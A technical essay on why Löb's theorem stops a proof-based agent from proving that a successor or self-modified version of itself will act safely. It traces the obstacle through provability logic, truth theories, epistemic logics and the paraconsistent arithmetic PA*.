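# Acting only on proof in nonclassical logics that trust themselves

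## Acting only on proof, and how Löb's theorem blocks trust in a successor

A proof-based agent is an idealised decision-maker that takes an action only after proving, in some formal theory, that the action will achieve its goal. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied when such an agent can approve the construction of another agent that works the same way. They call this "tiling" because the design repeats from one generation to the next, like the pattern on a tiled floor. In ordinary logic, the natural argument for approval fails because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

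Löb's theorem depends on features of ordinary logic and arithmetic. Logicians have built systems that lack one or another of these features, and some of them prove something like their own soundness, meaning that whatever they prove is true. An agent that reasoned in such a system might be able to approve its successors. But whether acting only on proof would still protect the agent depends on which steps of the approval argument remain valid in the new logic.

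### The agent and its rule

Call the agent's theory T and its goal G. T consists of axioms and rules of inference, in a language rich enough to describe the agent's surroundings and the agent itself. G is a sentence of that language. For a machine that runs the floodgates of a dam, G might be "the water never rises above the wall". The machine obeys one rule, the *action criterion*: it takes action a only if T proves "if a, then G". (The letter a names the action and also abbreviates the sentence that the agent takes it.)

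The criterion limits which actions the agent may take but never requires it to act. An agent that proves nothing does nothing, and at a dam that can also be disastrous. But if T's axioms are true and its rules lead only from truths to truths, then "if a, then G" is true whenever T proves it, so any gate the machine does open is safe to open.

A *successor* is an agent that another agent builds, or an agent's later self after it has rewritten its program. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes agents whose model of the world has to include their own machinery, which can be altered like anything else in the world. On this view, an agent that rewrites its own code is building an agent, so the same reasoning covers both kinds of successor.

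Building a successor is an action, so the criterion requires the parent to first prove "if I build this successor, then G". Proving what the criterion requires for an action is called *licensing* the action. To license a successor, the parent has to reason from the successor's design about all its possible actions at once. It can't check each future action individually, because it wants the successor to find plans that the parent hasn't found.

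### The licensing inference

Suppose the successor has the same theory T, goal G and action criterion as the parent. Let □φ mean "T proves φ". The parent's argument requires two principles. *Release* is the principle that if T proves φ, then φ (□φ → φ). *Detachment*, also called modus ponens, is the rule that B follows from A and "if A, then B".

1. Suppose the parent builds the successor, and the successor takes some action b.
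2. By design, the successor takes b only if T proves "if b, then G". So □(b → G).
3. By release, b → G.
4. The successor takes b, by step 1. So by detachment, G.
5. Nothing so far depended on which action b was. The parent generalises: whatever action the successor takes, G.
6. The parent discharges the supposition and obtains the theorem "if the parent builds the successor, then G".
7. This theorem is what the action criterion demands, and the parent builds the successor.

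Step 6 does not quite follow from step 5, because a successor that never acts might not bring about G. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, adds the premise that the parent can prove the successor will take some action once active. He suggests two ways to make this premise harmless. There may be a slow brute-force method of reaching G that the successor can always fall back on while it looks for a quicker one. Or the designers may define G so that an exhaustive search that finds nothing counts as an acceptable outcome.

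The parent supposes that the successor takes b, and uses this supposition at step 2, to conclude that a proof exists, and again at step 4, to derive G. The design gives b → □(b → G), and release gives □(b → G) → (b → G). Together these imply b → (b → G). The parent wants b → G, and to get it the parent must count two uses of b as one, a step called *contraction*. This step is easy to overlook in ordinary logic, where a premise can be used any number of times. Some of the logics that escape Löb's theorem do so by dropping contraction.

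The seven steps concern only what the parent can prove. There is also an *outer requirement*: when the agent acts on a proof of "if a, then G", G must in fact come about. T can fail this requirement even if every inference is valid, for example because an axiom understates how fast the river rises. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an online essay about this problem, gives the example of a chess-playing agent that is unaware of castling and so reaches false conclusions about positions where castling matters. A classical theory with true axioms meets the outer requirement automatically, because valid rules never lead from truth to falsehood. There is no such automatic guarantee in a logic where a sentence can be both true and false, or neither.

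### How arithmetic represents proofs

Step 2 requires T to contain sentences about proofs in T, and the standard way to express these is in arithmetic. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the usual textbook theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms cover zero, adding one, addition and multiplication. It also includes induction, the principle that if zero has a property, and the next number has it whenever a number does, then every number has it. Induction is an infinite family of axioms, one for each formula, but a computer can check whether a sentence belongs to the family.

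PA's formulas are overtly about numbers, so they can describe sentences and proofs only through a code. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, Kurt Gödel gave every symbol a number and then coded each sequence of symbols as a single number. A formula is a sequence of symbols, and a proof is a sequence of formulas, so each gets a code number. Checking whether the number p codes a correct proof of the sentence with code n is a finite calculation, and a formula of arithmetic can express it. The *provability predicate* is the formula for "some number p codes a correct proof of the sentence with code n". From here on, □φ abbreviates this formula with the code of φ in place of n.

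Almost all of the theory of □ follows from three facts, which logicians call the derivability conditions. Löb isolated them, and they hold for PA and any reasonable theory that extends it.

- *Necessitation*: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ. A proof of φ has a definite code number, and T can carry out the calculation that checks it.
- *Distribution*: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of a conditional and a proof of its antecedent, one more line gives a proof of the consequent. This is detachment again, at the level of codes.
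- *Iteration*: T proves □φ → □□φ. This is necessitation turned into a theorem of T.

The list does not include release. Necessitation is also asymmetric. If T does *not* prove φ, it does not follow that T proves ¬□φ. A calculation in T can confirm a proof, but showing that no proof exists would require ruling out infinitely many numbers.

The last ingredient is self-reference. The diagonal lemma says that for any property C that a formula of arithmetic can express, there is a sentence B such that T proves B ↔ C(code of B). The proofs need only this equivalence. It doesn't make the two sides the same in meaning, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the common gloss, that B attributes the property to itself, suggests too much. Taking C to be unprovability in T gives Gödel's sentence, which T proves equivalent to the claim that T does not prove it.

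### Löb's theorem, line by line

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case. If T proves H ↔ □H, so that H is equivalent to its own provability, does T prove H? The answer isn't obvious, since H could apparently be true and provable or false and unprovable. Three years later, Löb showed that T does prove H, as an instance of a more general theorem. For every sentence A, if T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

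The proof begins with a sentence B for which T proves B ↔ (□B → A). The diagonal lemma guarantees that such a sentence exists. The table follows the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* and includes the steps that the entry leaves to "some propositional reasoning". "Chaining" means inferring "if P, then R" from "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then R".

| Line | T proves | Reason |
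|---|---|---|
| 1 | B → (□B → A) | diagonal lemma, left to right |
| 2 | □(B → (□B → A)) | necessitation, from 1 |
| 3 | □B → □(□B → A) | distribution and 2, by **detachment** |
| 4 | □(□B → A) → (□□B → □A) | distribution |
| 5 | □B → (□□B → □A) | 3 and 4, by **chaining** |
| 6 | □B → □□B | iteration |
| 7 | □B → (□B → □A) | 5 and 6, by **chaining** |
| 8 | □B → □A | 7, by **contraction** |
| 9 | □A → A | the assumption: release for A |
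| 10 | □B → A | 8 and 9, by **chaining** |
| 11 | (□B → A) → B | diagonal lemma, right to left |
| 12 | B | 10 and 11, by **detachment** |
| 13 | □B | necessitation, from 12 |
| 14 | A | 10 and 13, by **detachment** |

Lines 1 to 8 hold for every sentence A and assume nothing about release. They show that a proof of B would yield a proof of A. Line 8 needs contraction because the argument has used □B twice, once to get a proof of □B → A and once, through iteration, to get a proof of □B. Only line 9 uses release. The remaining steps use line 10 twice, first to prove B and then to derive A from □B. Reusing line 10 differs from contraction because it treats a proved result as a lemma for further proofs, and a logic can restrict that too.

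Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where A is a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1, written ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the claim that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this claim then T proves ⊥, so a consistent T does not prove its own consistency.

One of Weaver's examples helps explain why T cannot pass from □φ to φ, by showing that a consistent theory can prove □φ without proving φ. The example is PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, then by the second incompleteness theorem it cannot refute this axiom, so the enlarged theory is also consistent and does not prove 0 = 1. Yet the enlarged theory proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1, even though none of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on is such a code.

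### Why the parent cannot finish the argument

At step 3 the parent applies release to the sentence b → G, for every action b open to the successor. By Löb's theorem, T proves □(b → G) → (b → G) only if T already proves b → G. So the inference succeeds for actions that the parent could justify on its own, but stops at step 2 for all the others, which are the reason for having a successor. The *Löbian obstacle* is that the parent can prove that the successor will act only on a proof, but can't conclude from this that the action will work.

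No argument from the successor's design alone can reach step 6 without release. Suppose T could prove, for some action b, that the design makes b safe: (b → □(b → G)) → (b → G). Now assume □(b → G). Then b → □(b → G) is true, since a conditional with a true consequent is true, and so b → G follows. T has thereby proved □(b → G) → (b → G), which is release for the sentence b → G. A parent with further information about the successor may do better, for instance if it can prove that the successor only ever chooses among three actions the parent has already checked. The parent's confidence then comes entirely from that information, not from the successor's proofs.

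Adding release to T by fiat is worse than doing without it. If a classical theory proved release, for its own provability predicate, for every sentence of the form b → G, then by Löb's theorem it would prove b → G for every b. Suppose b is opening all the floodgates at once. The theory would prove that this keeps the water below the wall, so the criterion would let even the parent do it. The theory need not be inconsistent for this to happen. If it proved release for all sentences, including ⊥, it would also prove ⊥, and because an inconsistent classical theory proves every sentence, the guard would exclude nothing.

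Weaver distinguishes the obstacle from some milder problems. In one, which he calls naturalistic trust, an agent builds an assistant that only proves theorems and takes no actions. The assistant reports that it has proved A, the sentence the agent needs before it may act. The agent has now established □A but still can't conclude A, so it has to get the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows how the check will come out. In another, reflective trust, the agent has a short proof that a proof of A exists, but the proof of A itself is too long for anyone to write down. An easy fix for both is to change the agent's instructions so that it may act on a proof of □A wherever it could act on a proof of A. Weaver, whose own remedy extends this idea from provability to assertibility, points out that a successor which acts for itself is a harder case, because the parent has to vouch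 in advance for every judgement the successor might make, not just for a single reported theorem.

Widening the criterion further is risky, because a careless version permits every action. Suppose the designers let an action b pass if T proves a sentence C, where C is equivalent to "(b → G), or □C". The diagonal lemma supplies such a sentence. The intention is reasonable: b should pass if it is provably safe, or if T proves that it passes, or if T proves that T proves it, and so on. But T proves □C → C, since □C is one of the two alternatives in C. By Löb's theorem, T then proves C for every action, including the one that opens all the floodgates. C is nearly Henkin's sentence, which asserts its own provability and which Löb showed to be provable.

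The parent can still build a successor with a strictly weaker theory, because a stronger theory can prove release for a weaker one. But each generation's theory is then weaker than the last, and a finite supply of such theories eventually runs out. This is why Yudkowsky and Herreshoff turned to infinite sequences of theories that trust one another.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the difficulty comes entirely from treating reasoning as pure symbol manipulation. It claims that every agent that acts on its conclusions must already believe that its logic is sound for the world it lives in. That belief is about how symbols relate to things, so it lies outside the logic, and no agent can prove it or needs to. A parent with this belief can extend it to proofs from any source, including a successor. A commenter objected that this merely produces a new system, made up of the old logic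 L and a belief that L is sound. An agent with the new system can trust agents that use L, but not agents that, like itself, also hold the extra belief. The essay's author replied that the parent doesn't need the successor to hold the belief, only to reason soundly in L.

The objection holds. A belief that doesn't change the agent's behaviour can't license any new action. If the belief does change what the agent does, the agent is in effect acting on proofs in L plus an axiom, and a successor of the same design will do the same. The essay's answer is to give the extra belief to the parent but not to the successor, which again makes the successor strictly weaker. The essay is right about the outer requirement, which no proof inside T can satisfy.

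### How far the theorem reaches

Arbital's *Löb's theorem* notes that the result holds in arithmetics much weaker than Peano's and applies to every predicate that satisfies the derivability conditions, whatever the predicate is meant to express. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) extends this to knowledge and belief. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers commonly model agents with the modal logics S4, S5 and KD45, in which the box means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". These logics contain the counterparts of necessitation, distribution and iteration, and the paper shows that they become inconsistent once the language admits self-referential sentences. Knowledge satisfies release because knowing something implies that it is true. Belief has no such implication, but KD45 does require that an agent never believe a contradiction. This is release for ⊥, which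 is enough for Löb's theorem to make the logic inconsistent.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong gave no positive result about tiling, but the paper sketches some for agents that maximise expected utility. Those agents follow a different rule for acting as well as a different logic, so the results leave open what happens to an agent that still acts only on proof and changes only its logic.

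If such an agent's theory proves release for its own provability predicate but does not prove everything, it must lack something used in the fourteen lines of Löb's proof: the self-referential sentence B, one of the derivability conditions, chaining, contraction, detachment, or the free use of lemmas. But the licensing inference uses several of the same resources. Without detachment, Löb's proof fails at line 3, and the parent, which has both b and b → G at step 4, cannot conclude G. Without contraction, Löb's proof fails at line 8, and the parent is left with b → (b → G), unless the logic offers some other way to use b twice.

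## What it means for a formal theory to trust itself

At step 3 of the licensing inference, the parent needs release for sentences that it has not proved. Several other claims also go by the name of self-trust, or of a theory "proving its own soundness", and most of them do not supply what step 3 needs. Four are common:

- *Consistency*: T proves ¬□⊥, the statement that T does not prove 0 = 1.
- *Conditional release*: T proves □φ → φ for every sentence φ.
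- *Release as a rule*: once T has proved □φ, it may infer φ.
- *A weaker status*: T proves that all its theorems have some property other than truth.

The licensing inference uses conditional release. At step 5 the parent generalises over all the successor's actions, so it needs a form of release that covers them all at once. Weaver states conditional release for formulas with variables: for every number n, if T proves A(n), then A(n). If n ranges over the code numbers of actions, the parent can apply this to actions it could never list one by one.

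If a theory proves only that its theorems have some status weaker than truth, the parent learns only that "if b, then G" has that status. Weaver's systems prove that their theorems are assertible, and in a logic that tolerates contradictions the status might be "true, and perhaps false as well". Neither status gives the parent G unless the designers also change the action criterion or add some way to infer truth from the status.

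### What consistency would license

A consistent theory can prove falsehoods, but consistency is enough to rule them out among Π1 sentences. A Π1 sentence is a claim that every number passes some check a computer can carry out. If the dam's machine models the river as a step-by-step computation, "the water never rises above the wall" is Π1, because a computer can check the water level at each step.

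Suppose that T proves its own consistency and that φ is Π1, meaning that φ is true exactly when every number passes some computable check. Then T proves □φ → φ. If φ were false, some number would fail the check, and T could carry out that check and prove ¬φ. Peano arithmetic proves this implication, ¬φ → □¬φ. If □φ also held, T would be inconsistent, which contradicts the consistency statement T proves. So a parent that could prove its own consistency could license a successor whose goal is a safety condition of this form. However, Gödel's second theorem prevents a consistent classical theory of this kind from proving its own consistency.

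An easier way to prove consistency does not have this benefit. *Proving Unprovability* (Whittle, 2017) describes theories with consistency "built in". For example, Peano arithmetic can be modified so that a proof of φ doesn't count if there is an equally short or shorter proof of its negation. The modified theory can prove that it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and it has the same theorems as Peano arithmetic if Peano arithmetic is consistent. Whittle objects that this trivialises the question. The same modification makes even Frege's system of logic consistent, although the original is famously inconsistent.

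The Π1 argument also fails for the modified theory. If φ is false, ¬φ has an ordinary proof, but that proof doesn't count in the modified theory if φ has a shorter one. A successor built on this theory would never act on two contradictory theorems, but it could still open the floodgates because of the false one.

### Why a rule is not enough

Release as a rule adds no theorems to T if T's theorems about numbers are true, because then T proves □φ only if it proves φ. The rule causes problems only in a theory like the earlier example, which falsely proves Peano arithmetic inconsistent. That theory also proves its own inconsistency, □⊥, from which the rule would derive ⊥.

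The rule requires a proved premise, so it does not help the parent, which has derived □(b → G) only by supposing that the successor takes b. Nobody has found a proof of b → G yet, and for most actions there will be none, because the successor will never take them.

One of Weaver's examples shows the difference. Suppose an agent may act once it has established A, and it proves "A, or T proves A". A should hold either way. With conditional release, the agent can reason by cases, since A is given in the first case and follows from □A in the second. With only the rule, it cannot conclude A, because it has proved neither alternative separately.

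A stronger rule would let T infer "for all n, A(n)" whenever it has proved "for all n, T proves A(n)". Weaver shows that no consistent, computably axiomatised classical theory that includes Peano arithmetic is closed under this rule. Let A(n) be the statement that n does not code a proof in T of 0 = 1. T can prove that it proves A(n) for every n, by considering two cases. If n does not code such a proof, T can confirm this by calculation. If n does code one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). The stronger rule would then let T infer that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent.

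In *Disarming a Paradox of Validity*, Field finds the same gap in an argument by the philosophers JC Beall and Julien Murzi. They accept a schema that lets one use a validity claim once it has been established, but their paradox uses such a claim as an assumption, which the schema does not cover.

Some logics permit release inside a supposition but do not prove conditional release. They restrict *conditional proof*, the rule that turns a derivation of B from A into the theorem "if A, then B". Field favours this restriction as a response to the paradoxes of truth. In these logics, the parent's argument fails at step 6 instead of step 3. The parent can suppose that it builds the successor and derive G, but it cannot discharge the supposition to get the theorem that the action criterion requires.

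### Montague's theorem

Dropping distribution or iteration, both of which Löb's proof uses, is not enough to let a predicate satisfy conditional release for every sentence. In 1963 the logician Richard Montague proved that release, necessitation and self-reference are together contradictory in classical logic, even without those two laws. Let □ stand for any predicate of sentences, such as "provable" or "known", and let G* be a sentence equivalent to the claim that G* does not have that property.

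1. G* ↔ ¬□G*, by the diagonal lemma.
2. □G* → G*, by release.
3. □G* → ¬□G*, by chaining 2 and 1.
4. ¬□G*, from 3.
5. G*, from 1 and 4.
6. □G*, from 5 by necessitation.

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other. Line 4 uses contraction again, because ¬□G* amounts to □G* → ⊥, so line 3 uses □G* twice to reach an absurdity. The argument does not require the agent to know that it knows each thing it knows. Schwarz stresses this when presenting the version for knowledge in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, and adds that a computer need not be able to list the known sentences.

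Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* tries the approach that Montague's theorem rules out. It uses possible worlds, where an agent knows φ if φ holds in every world that its information leaves open. The logic of an operator depends on which worlds are open from which. If every world is open from itself, knowledge implies truth. If each world has at least one world open from it, the agent never believes a contradiction.

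In the paper, a logic *crashes* if it derives Löb's theorem for some operator whose open worlds satisfy either of these conditions. A logic is *Löb-safe* if every operator either lacks one of the ingredients of Löb's theorem or sometimes leaves no world open. Ahrenbach removes one ingredient, *positive introspection*, the principle that if the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it, and likewise for belief. This principle is the counterpart of iteration.

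The paper offers two systems. In both, K means "the agent knows" and B means "the agent believes".

| Axiom | Formula | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution for knowledge | K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) | both systems |
| Truth | Kφ → φ | both systems |
| Distribution for belief | B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ) | both systems |
| Belief consistency | Bφ → ¬B¬φ | both systems |
| Knowledge entails belief | Kφ → Bφ | both systems |
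| Reasonable belief | Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ | stronger system |
| Supported belief | Bφ → ¬K¬Kφ | weaker system |

Reasonable belief is the principle that if the agent believes φ, it does not believe that it fails to know φ. Supported belief is the weaker principle that if the agent believes φ, it does not *know* that it fails to know φ. The rules are detachment and necessitation for knowledge.

Both systems are Löb-safe by the paper's definition, but they are inconsistent for the agents they are meant to describe. They contain the truth axiom and necessitation for K, and the paper requires a logic for reflective agents to admit self-referential sentences. Substituting K for □ in the six lines above then gives a contradiction.

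The paper's safety proofs miss this because they rely on possible-world models, and no model of the required kind can contain a sentence G* that is equivalent to ¬KG* in every world. If G* were false in some world, KG* would be true there, and because that world is open from itself, G* would be true there too. So G* would have to be true in every world. But then the agent would know G* in every world, which would make G* false. The proofs therefore hold only for a language without self-reference, and Ahrenbach considers such a language too poor.

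The sentence "the agent does not believe this sentence" does not cause this problem for belief alone. If there are two worlds, and in each the agent considers only the other possible, the sentence can be true in one and false in the other without contradiction. But belief does not satisfy release, so a parent that knows what its successor believes still can't conclude that the belief is true.

Schwarz suggests that the easiest way to block the paradox for knowledge is to deny that working through the proof of G* gives you knowledge of G*. This would be awkward for a proof-based agent, because it would have a correct proof from premises it knows and would have to refuse to count the conclusion as known.

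### Classical arithmetic brings Löb's theorem back

If changing the laws of the box can't avoid Löb's theorem, the remaining option is to change the logic. Many nonclassical logicians want to change as little as possible. They blame the paradoxes on truth, so they give up classical logic only for sentences about truth and keep it for ordinary mathematics. But Löb's theorem still constrains an agent whose theory does this, as the following argument shows.

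1. A computer can list T's axioms and check each use of its rules. A proof-based agent needs this, because it has to recognise a proof when it finds one.
2. So T's provability predicate is arithmetical, whatever the proved sentence is about and whatever logic the proof uses.
3. T includes Peano arithmetic and reasons classically about arithmetical sentences.
4. So T satisfies the derivability conditions for arithmetical sentences, for the same reasons as Peano arithmetic.
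5. Let φ be any arithmetical sentence. Löb's proof needs a sentence B equivalent to □B → φ. Both □B and φ are arithmetical, so B is arithmetical too.
6. Every line of Löb's proof is then an arithmetical sentence, and T reasons about all of them classically. So if T proves □φ → φ, T proves φ.

Taking 0 = 1 for φ shows that such a theory can't have conditional release for every sentence unless it proves 0 = 1. Weaver similarly argues that adding a truth predicate based on Saul Kripke's theory of truth, which leaves paradoxical sentences without a truth value, does not let a consistent theory infer A from the statement that it proves A.

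If T keeps classical arithmetic, and its conditionals still chain and detach, Löb's theorem holds for *every* sentence A, including sentences about floodgates such as "if b, then G". Under those conditions, a designer can't avoid the theorem by treating sentences about the world, or about truth, nonclassically. Löb's proof uses contraction only at line 8, to go from □B → (□B → □A) to □B → □A. Every part of that step is a statement about provability, so it is arithmetical even when A is about floodgates. The rest of the proof needs only chaining and detachment. To block line 8, the designer would have to restrict contraction in arithmetic itself.

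Introducing a new predicate for provability doesn't help either. Whittle develops theories with a predicate that means "provable in this very theory", and argues that it need not obey the derivability conditions. His theories can prove their own consistency when it is stated with this predicate. But the successor searches for ordinary proofs, so the parent learns □(b → G) from its design, where □ is the arithmetical provability predicate. To use release for the new predicate, the parent would need the principle that if T proves φ, then φ has the new property. This principle and release for the new predicate together imply □φ → φ, and Löb's theorem applies to that.

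Schwarz sketches an argument that giving up Premise 1 would not be enough, though the premise may look like the weak point because a mind need not reason from a list that a computer could print. For any set of beliefs, we can consider everything that Peano arithmetic can deduce from them. If the believer always believes that it has the beliefs it has, then "deducible from my beliefs" satisfies the derivability conditions even if no computer can list the beliefs.

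### Why a truth predicate does not close the gap

One argument for a theory's own soundness seems to avoid the provability predicate. It gives the theory T an unrestricted truth predicate, so that "φ is true" and φ are equivalent for every sentence φ, including sentences about truth. Sentences that deny their own truth rule out such a predicate in classical logic, but many nonclassical logics were designed to allow one. One could then argue in T that its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, so by induction on the length of proofs, all its theorems are true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, T does not prove it.

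By Gödel's second theorem, this argument must fail somewhere if T is consistent and has enough arithmetic. In "Truth and the Unprovability of Consistency" (2006), Hartry Field argues that, for theories with an unrestricted truth predicate, it fails because T cannot affirm that its rules preserve truth. Detachment is the clearest case. To say that it preserves truth is to say that if "if P, then Q" and P are both true, then Q is true. Because truth is unrestricted, we can delete the word "true" within T, which leaves ((P → Q) ∧ P) → Q.

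That formula brings back *Curry's paradox*. Let C be the sentence "if this sentence is true, then 0 = 1", which is equivalent to C → ⊥. The formula gives ((C → ⊥) ∧ C) → ⊥. Replacing C → ⊥ with its equivalent C gives (C ∧ C) → ⊥, and since C ∧ C is equivalent to C, this gives C → ⊥. That is equivalent to C, so C holds, and detachment yields ⊥. An essay in Inference shows that Curry's paradox and the proof of Löb's theorem have the same structure, except that the paradox uses truth where the proof uses provability.

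So proofs in T can always use detachment, yet T may be unable to state, as a conditional, that detachment leads from truths to truths. As with release, T has the rule but not the conditional. Logicians disagree about how bad this is. As Murzi and Shapiro explain, Field rejects the claim that valid arguments always preserve truth, but he does not assert its negation, because he rejects the law that every claim is either true or false. Beall does assert that some valid arguments fail to preserve truth, though this does not commit him to a valid argument with true premises and an untrue conclusion. Murzi and Shapiro would restore the claim that valid arguments always preserve truth by restricting contraction.

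Field's diagnosis does not cover every theory of truth. Davey (2021), in *A Note on the Unprovability of Consistency in Formal Theories of Truth*, describes a classical theory whose axioms include, for each axiom, the statement that it is true, the statement that *this* statement is true, and so on. The theory proves that detachment preserves truth. It also proves that each of its axioms is true, but it can't prove the general statement that all of them are. Davey attributes this to the fact that the theory can't be axiomatized with a finite list of axioms. He also proves that whenever the theory proves "X is true", it proves X, so the theory has release for truth as a rule. It still can't prove its own consistency.

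### The remaining exits

A theory can avoid the conclusion of the six-premise argument by treating arithmetic nonclassically. Contradictions, truth-value gaps or limits on reusing premises would then have to affect statements about numbers, including statements about what T proves. Adopting a nonclassical logic doesn't guarantee that they will. Murzi and Shapiro cite a result by Greg Restall, who built arithmetic on a logic without contraction and obtained classical Peano arithmetic.

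Another way to avoid Löb's theorem is to use an arithmetic too weak to carry out its proof, which is how Dan Willard's systems can prove their own consistency. Murzi and Shapiro note that some arithmetics without contraction may also be too weak. Field concedes that someone could develop such an arithmetic and add an axiom scheme for its own soundness, but doubts that many people would find this worthwhile. The parent would still need enough arithmetic to describe its successor and to reason about all the successor's future proofs.

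The last option is to settle for a status other than truth. T keeps its classical arithmetic but gives up conditional release, and the designers must decide whether the new status is a good enough reason to open a floodgate.

Nonclassical arithmetic raises a problem that nonclassical truth does not. "The successor has a proof that opening gate 3 is safe" is an arithmetical sentence. If arithmetical sentences can be both true and false, the parent may have to conclude that the successor has such a proof and also that it has none. Field raises a related worry about validity. He thinks validity should regulate reasoning, but it might do so badly if we had to accept that some inferences were both valid and not valid.

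## Contradiction-tolerant logic and the failure of modus ponens

By Montague's theorem, a theory with release, necessitation and self-reference contradicts itself, and in classical logic it would then prove every action safe. In a *paraconsistent* logic, a contradiction does not imply every sentence. An agent that reasons in one could accept release for all sentences, contradict itself about a few strange ones, and perhaps still reason sensibly about floodgates.

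The Logic of Paradox (LP), which the philosopher Graham Priest published in 1979, is the paraconsistent logic that has been tried on this problem. An arithmetic based on LP can prove release, but LP lacks detachment, which the parent needs in order to use release.

### The Logic of Paradox

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) sets out LP with three truth values, ranked from highest to lowest: true only, both true and false, and false only. A sentence that is both true and false is called a *glut*. "Not A" swaps true and false, and is a glut if A is. "A or B" takes the higher value of its two parts, and "A and B" takes the lower. LP has no separate conditional, so "If A, then B" is short for "not A, or B", called the *material conditional* and written A ⊃ B.

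| A ⊃ B | B true only | B both | B false only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A true only** | true only | both | false only |
| **A both** | true only | both | both |
| **A false only** | true only | true only | true only |

"True only" and "both" are the *designated* values, meaning that a sentence with either value can be asserted. An inference is valid if its conclusion has a designated value whenever all its premises do. If A is a glut and B is false only, then A and "not A" are both designated and B is not, so a contradiction does not imply everything. An agent's designers can use this logic without believing that the world contains contradictions, because they can also read the values as a record of commitments, as in a database that has received conflicting reports.

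The same choice of values makes detachment invalid. If A is a glut and B is false only, then A ⊃ B is also a glut, so both premises can be asserted but the conclusion is false only. Chaining can also fail when the middle term is a glut. If A is true only, B is a glut and C is false only, then A ⊃ B and B ⊃ C are gluts, but A ⊃ C is false only. Contraction is still valid, because A ⊃ (A ⊃ B) is "not A, or not A, or B", which always has the same value as A ⊃ B.

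Detachment for this conditional has to fail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* gives the reason, an argument by the logician C. I. Lewis. If A and "not A" both hold, then for any statement B, "A or B" follows from A, and B follows from "A or B" and "not A". The second step is detachment in another form, so a logic that keeps the first step and does not let contradictions imply everything has to drop the second.

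Beall (2013) points out in *Free of detachment* that LP still has every logical truth of classical logic, including (A ∧ (A ⊃ B)) ⊃ B. LP has detachment as a conditional but not as a rule, which is the reverse of the theories of truth that Field favours.

### An arithmetic that proves release

In April 2015 a very early draft called *Paraconsistent Tiling Agents* appeared on an online forum for alignment research. It proposed that tiling agents reason in PA*, a version of Peano arithmetic with LP as its logic. PA* proves release for its own provability predicate. One commenter noted that the draft needs release for formulas with variables, as does the licensing inference.

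Another commenter asked which step of Löb's proof fails in PA*. The author didn't know, but replied that some step must fail because PA* has an unrestricted truth schema and does not prove everything. The author offered two guesses. The first was that (A ∧ (A → B)) → B fails in LP, but it holds for LP's own conditional. The second was that paraconsistent modal logics might lack the self-referential sentence the proof needs, but PA* is an arithmetic, and the diagonal lemma constructs that sentence using code numbers.

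Löb's proof uses detachment at lines 3, 12 and 14 and chaining at lines 5, 7 and 10, neither of which is valid in LP. The distribution law, which lines 3 and 4 rely on, also loses its justification, because proofs of a conditional and its antecedent no longer yield a proof of the consequent. But a theory with release can get close to the same conclusion by a shorter argument. For any sentence A, let B be the sentence □B ⊃ A.

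1. □B ⊃ B, by release.
2. □B ⊃ (□B ⊃ A), which is line 1 with the second B written out.
3. □B ⊃ A, by contraction.
4. B, which is line 3 under its other name.
5. □B, by necessitation.
6. A, from 3 and 5 by detachment.

LP allows the first five lines. So PA* proves both □B and □B ⊃ A, whatever A is, and would prove every sentence if it could detach just once more. Wherever A is false only, □B has to be a glut. (The argument takes B to be the very sentence □B ⊃ A. If self-reference supplies only a material equivalence between the two, line 2 already needs chaining, and the proof stops there.)

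The licensing inference depends on the same kind of step. The parent knows b ⊃ □(b ⊃ G) from the successor's design. It chains this with release for b ⊃ G, then contracts the result to get b ⊃ G. Contraction is valid in LP, but the chaining can fail because its middle term is a provability statement, which may be a glut. Suppose b is true only (the successor has opened the gate), G is false only (the water is over the wall), and □(b ⊃ G) is a glut. Then both premises are designated, so the parent can assert them, but b ⊃ G is false only.

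The designers need the provability statement □B to be a glut, since that is the only reason Löb's argument fails in PA*, but the parent's argument succeeds only if □(b ⊃ G) is not a glut for any action b.

### Which provability statements are gluts

A common defence of LP is that detachment is safe whenever the antecedent is not a glut. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares classical logic to Newtonian physics, which remains accurate for medium-sized objects, and says there is nothing wrong with using classical reasoning for sudoku puzzles, taxes and murder mysteries. The draft's author similarly said that almost everything of interest in PA* is consistent.

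A theory with release is sure to contain contradictions among its provability statements. One is Montague's contradiction, which Priest (2016), in *Gödel's Theorem*, derives from release in the form "not □φ, or φ". If G* is the sentence ¬□G*, release for G* is "¬□G*, or ¬□G*", so the theory proves G*, which is ¬□G*, and necessitation gives □G*. This derivation uses neither detachment nor chaining, so LP does not block it.

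Priest adds that this does not make the part of the theory without the provability predicate inconsistent. For a proof-based agent, however, provability is itself a formula of arithmetic, and the contradiction extends to statements about individual numbers. The derivation of G* is a proof with a code number, g, and the theory can prove by calculation that g codes a proof of G*. It also proves that no number codes a proof of G*, and therefore that g does not. A computer could settle whether g codes this proof by running a check.

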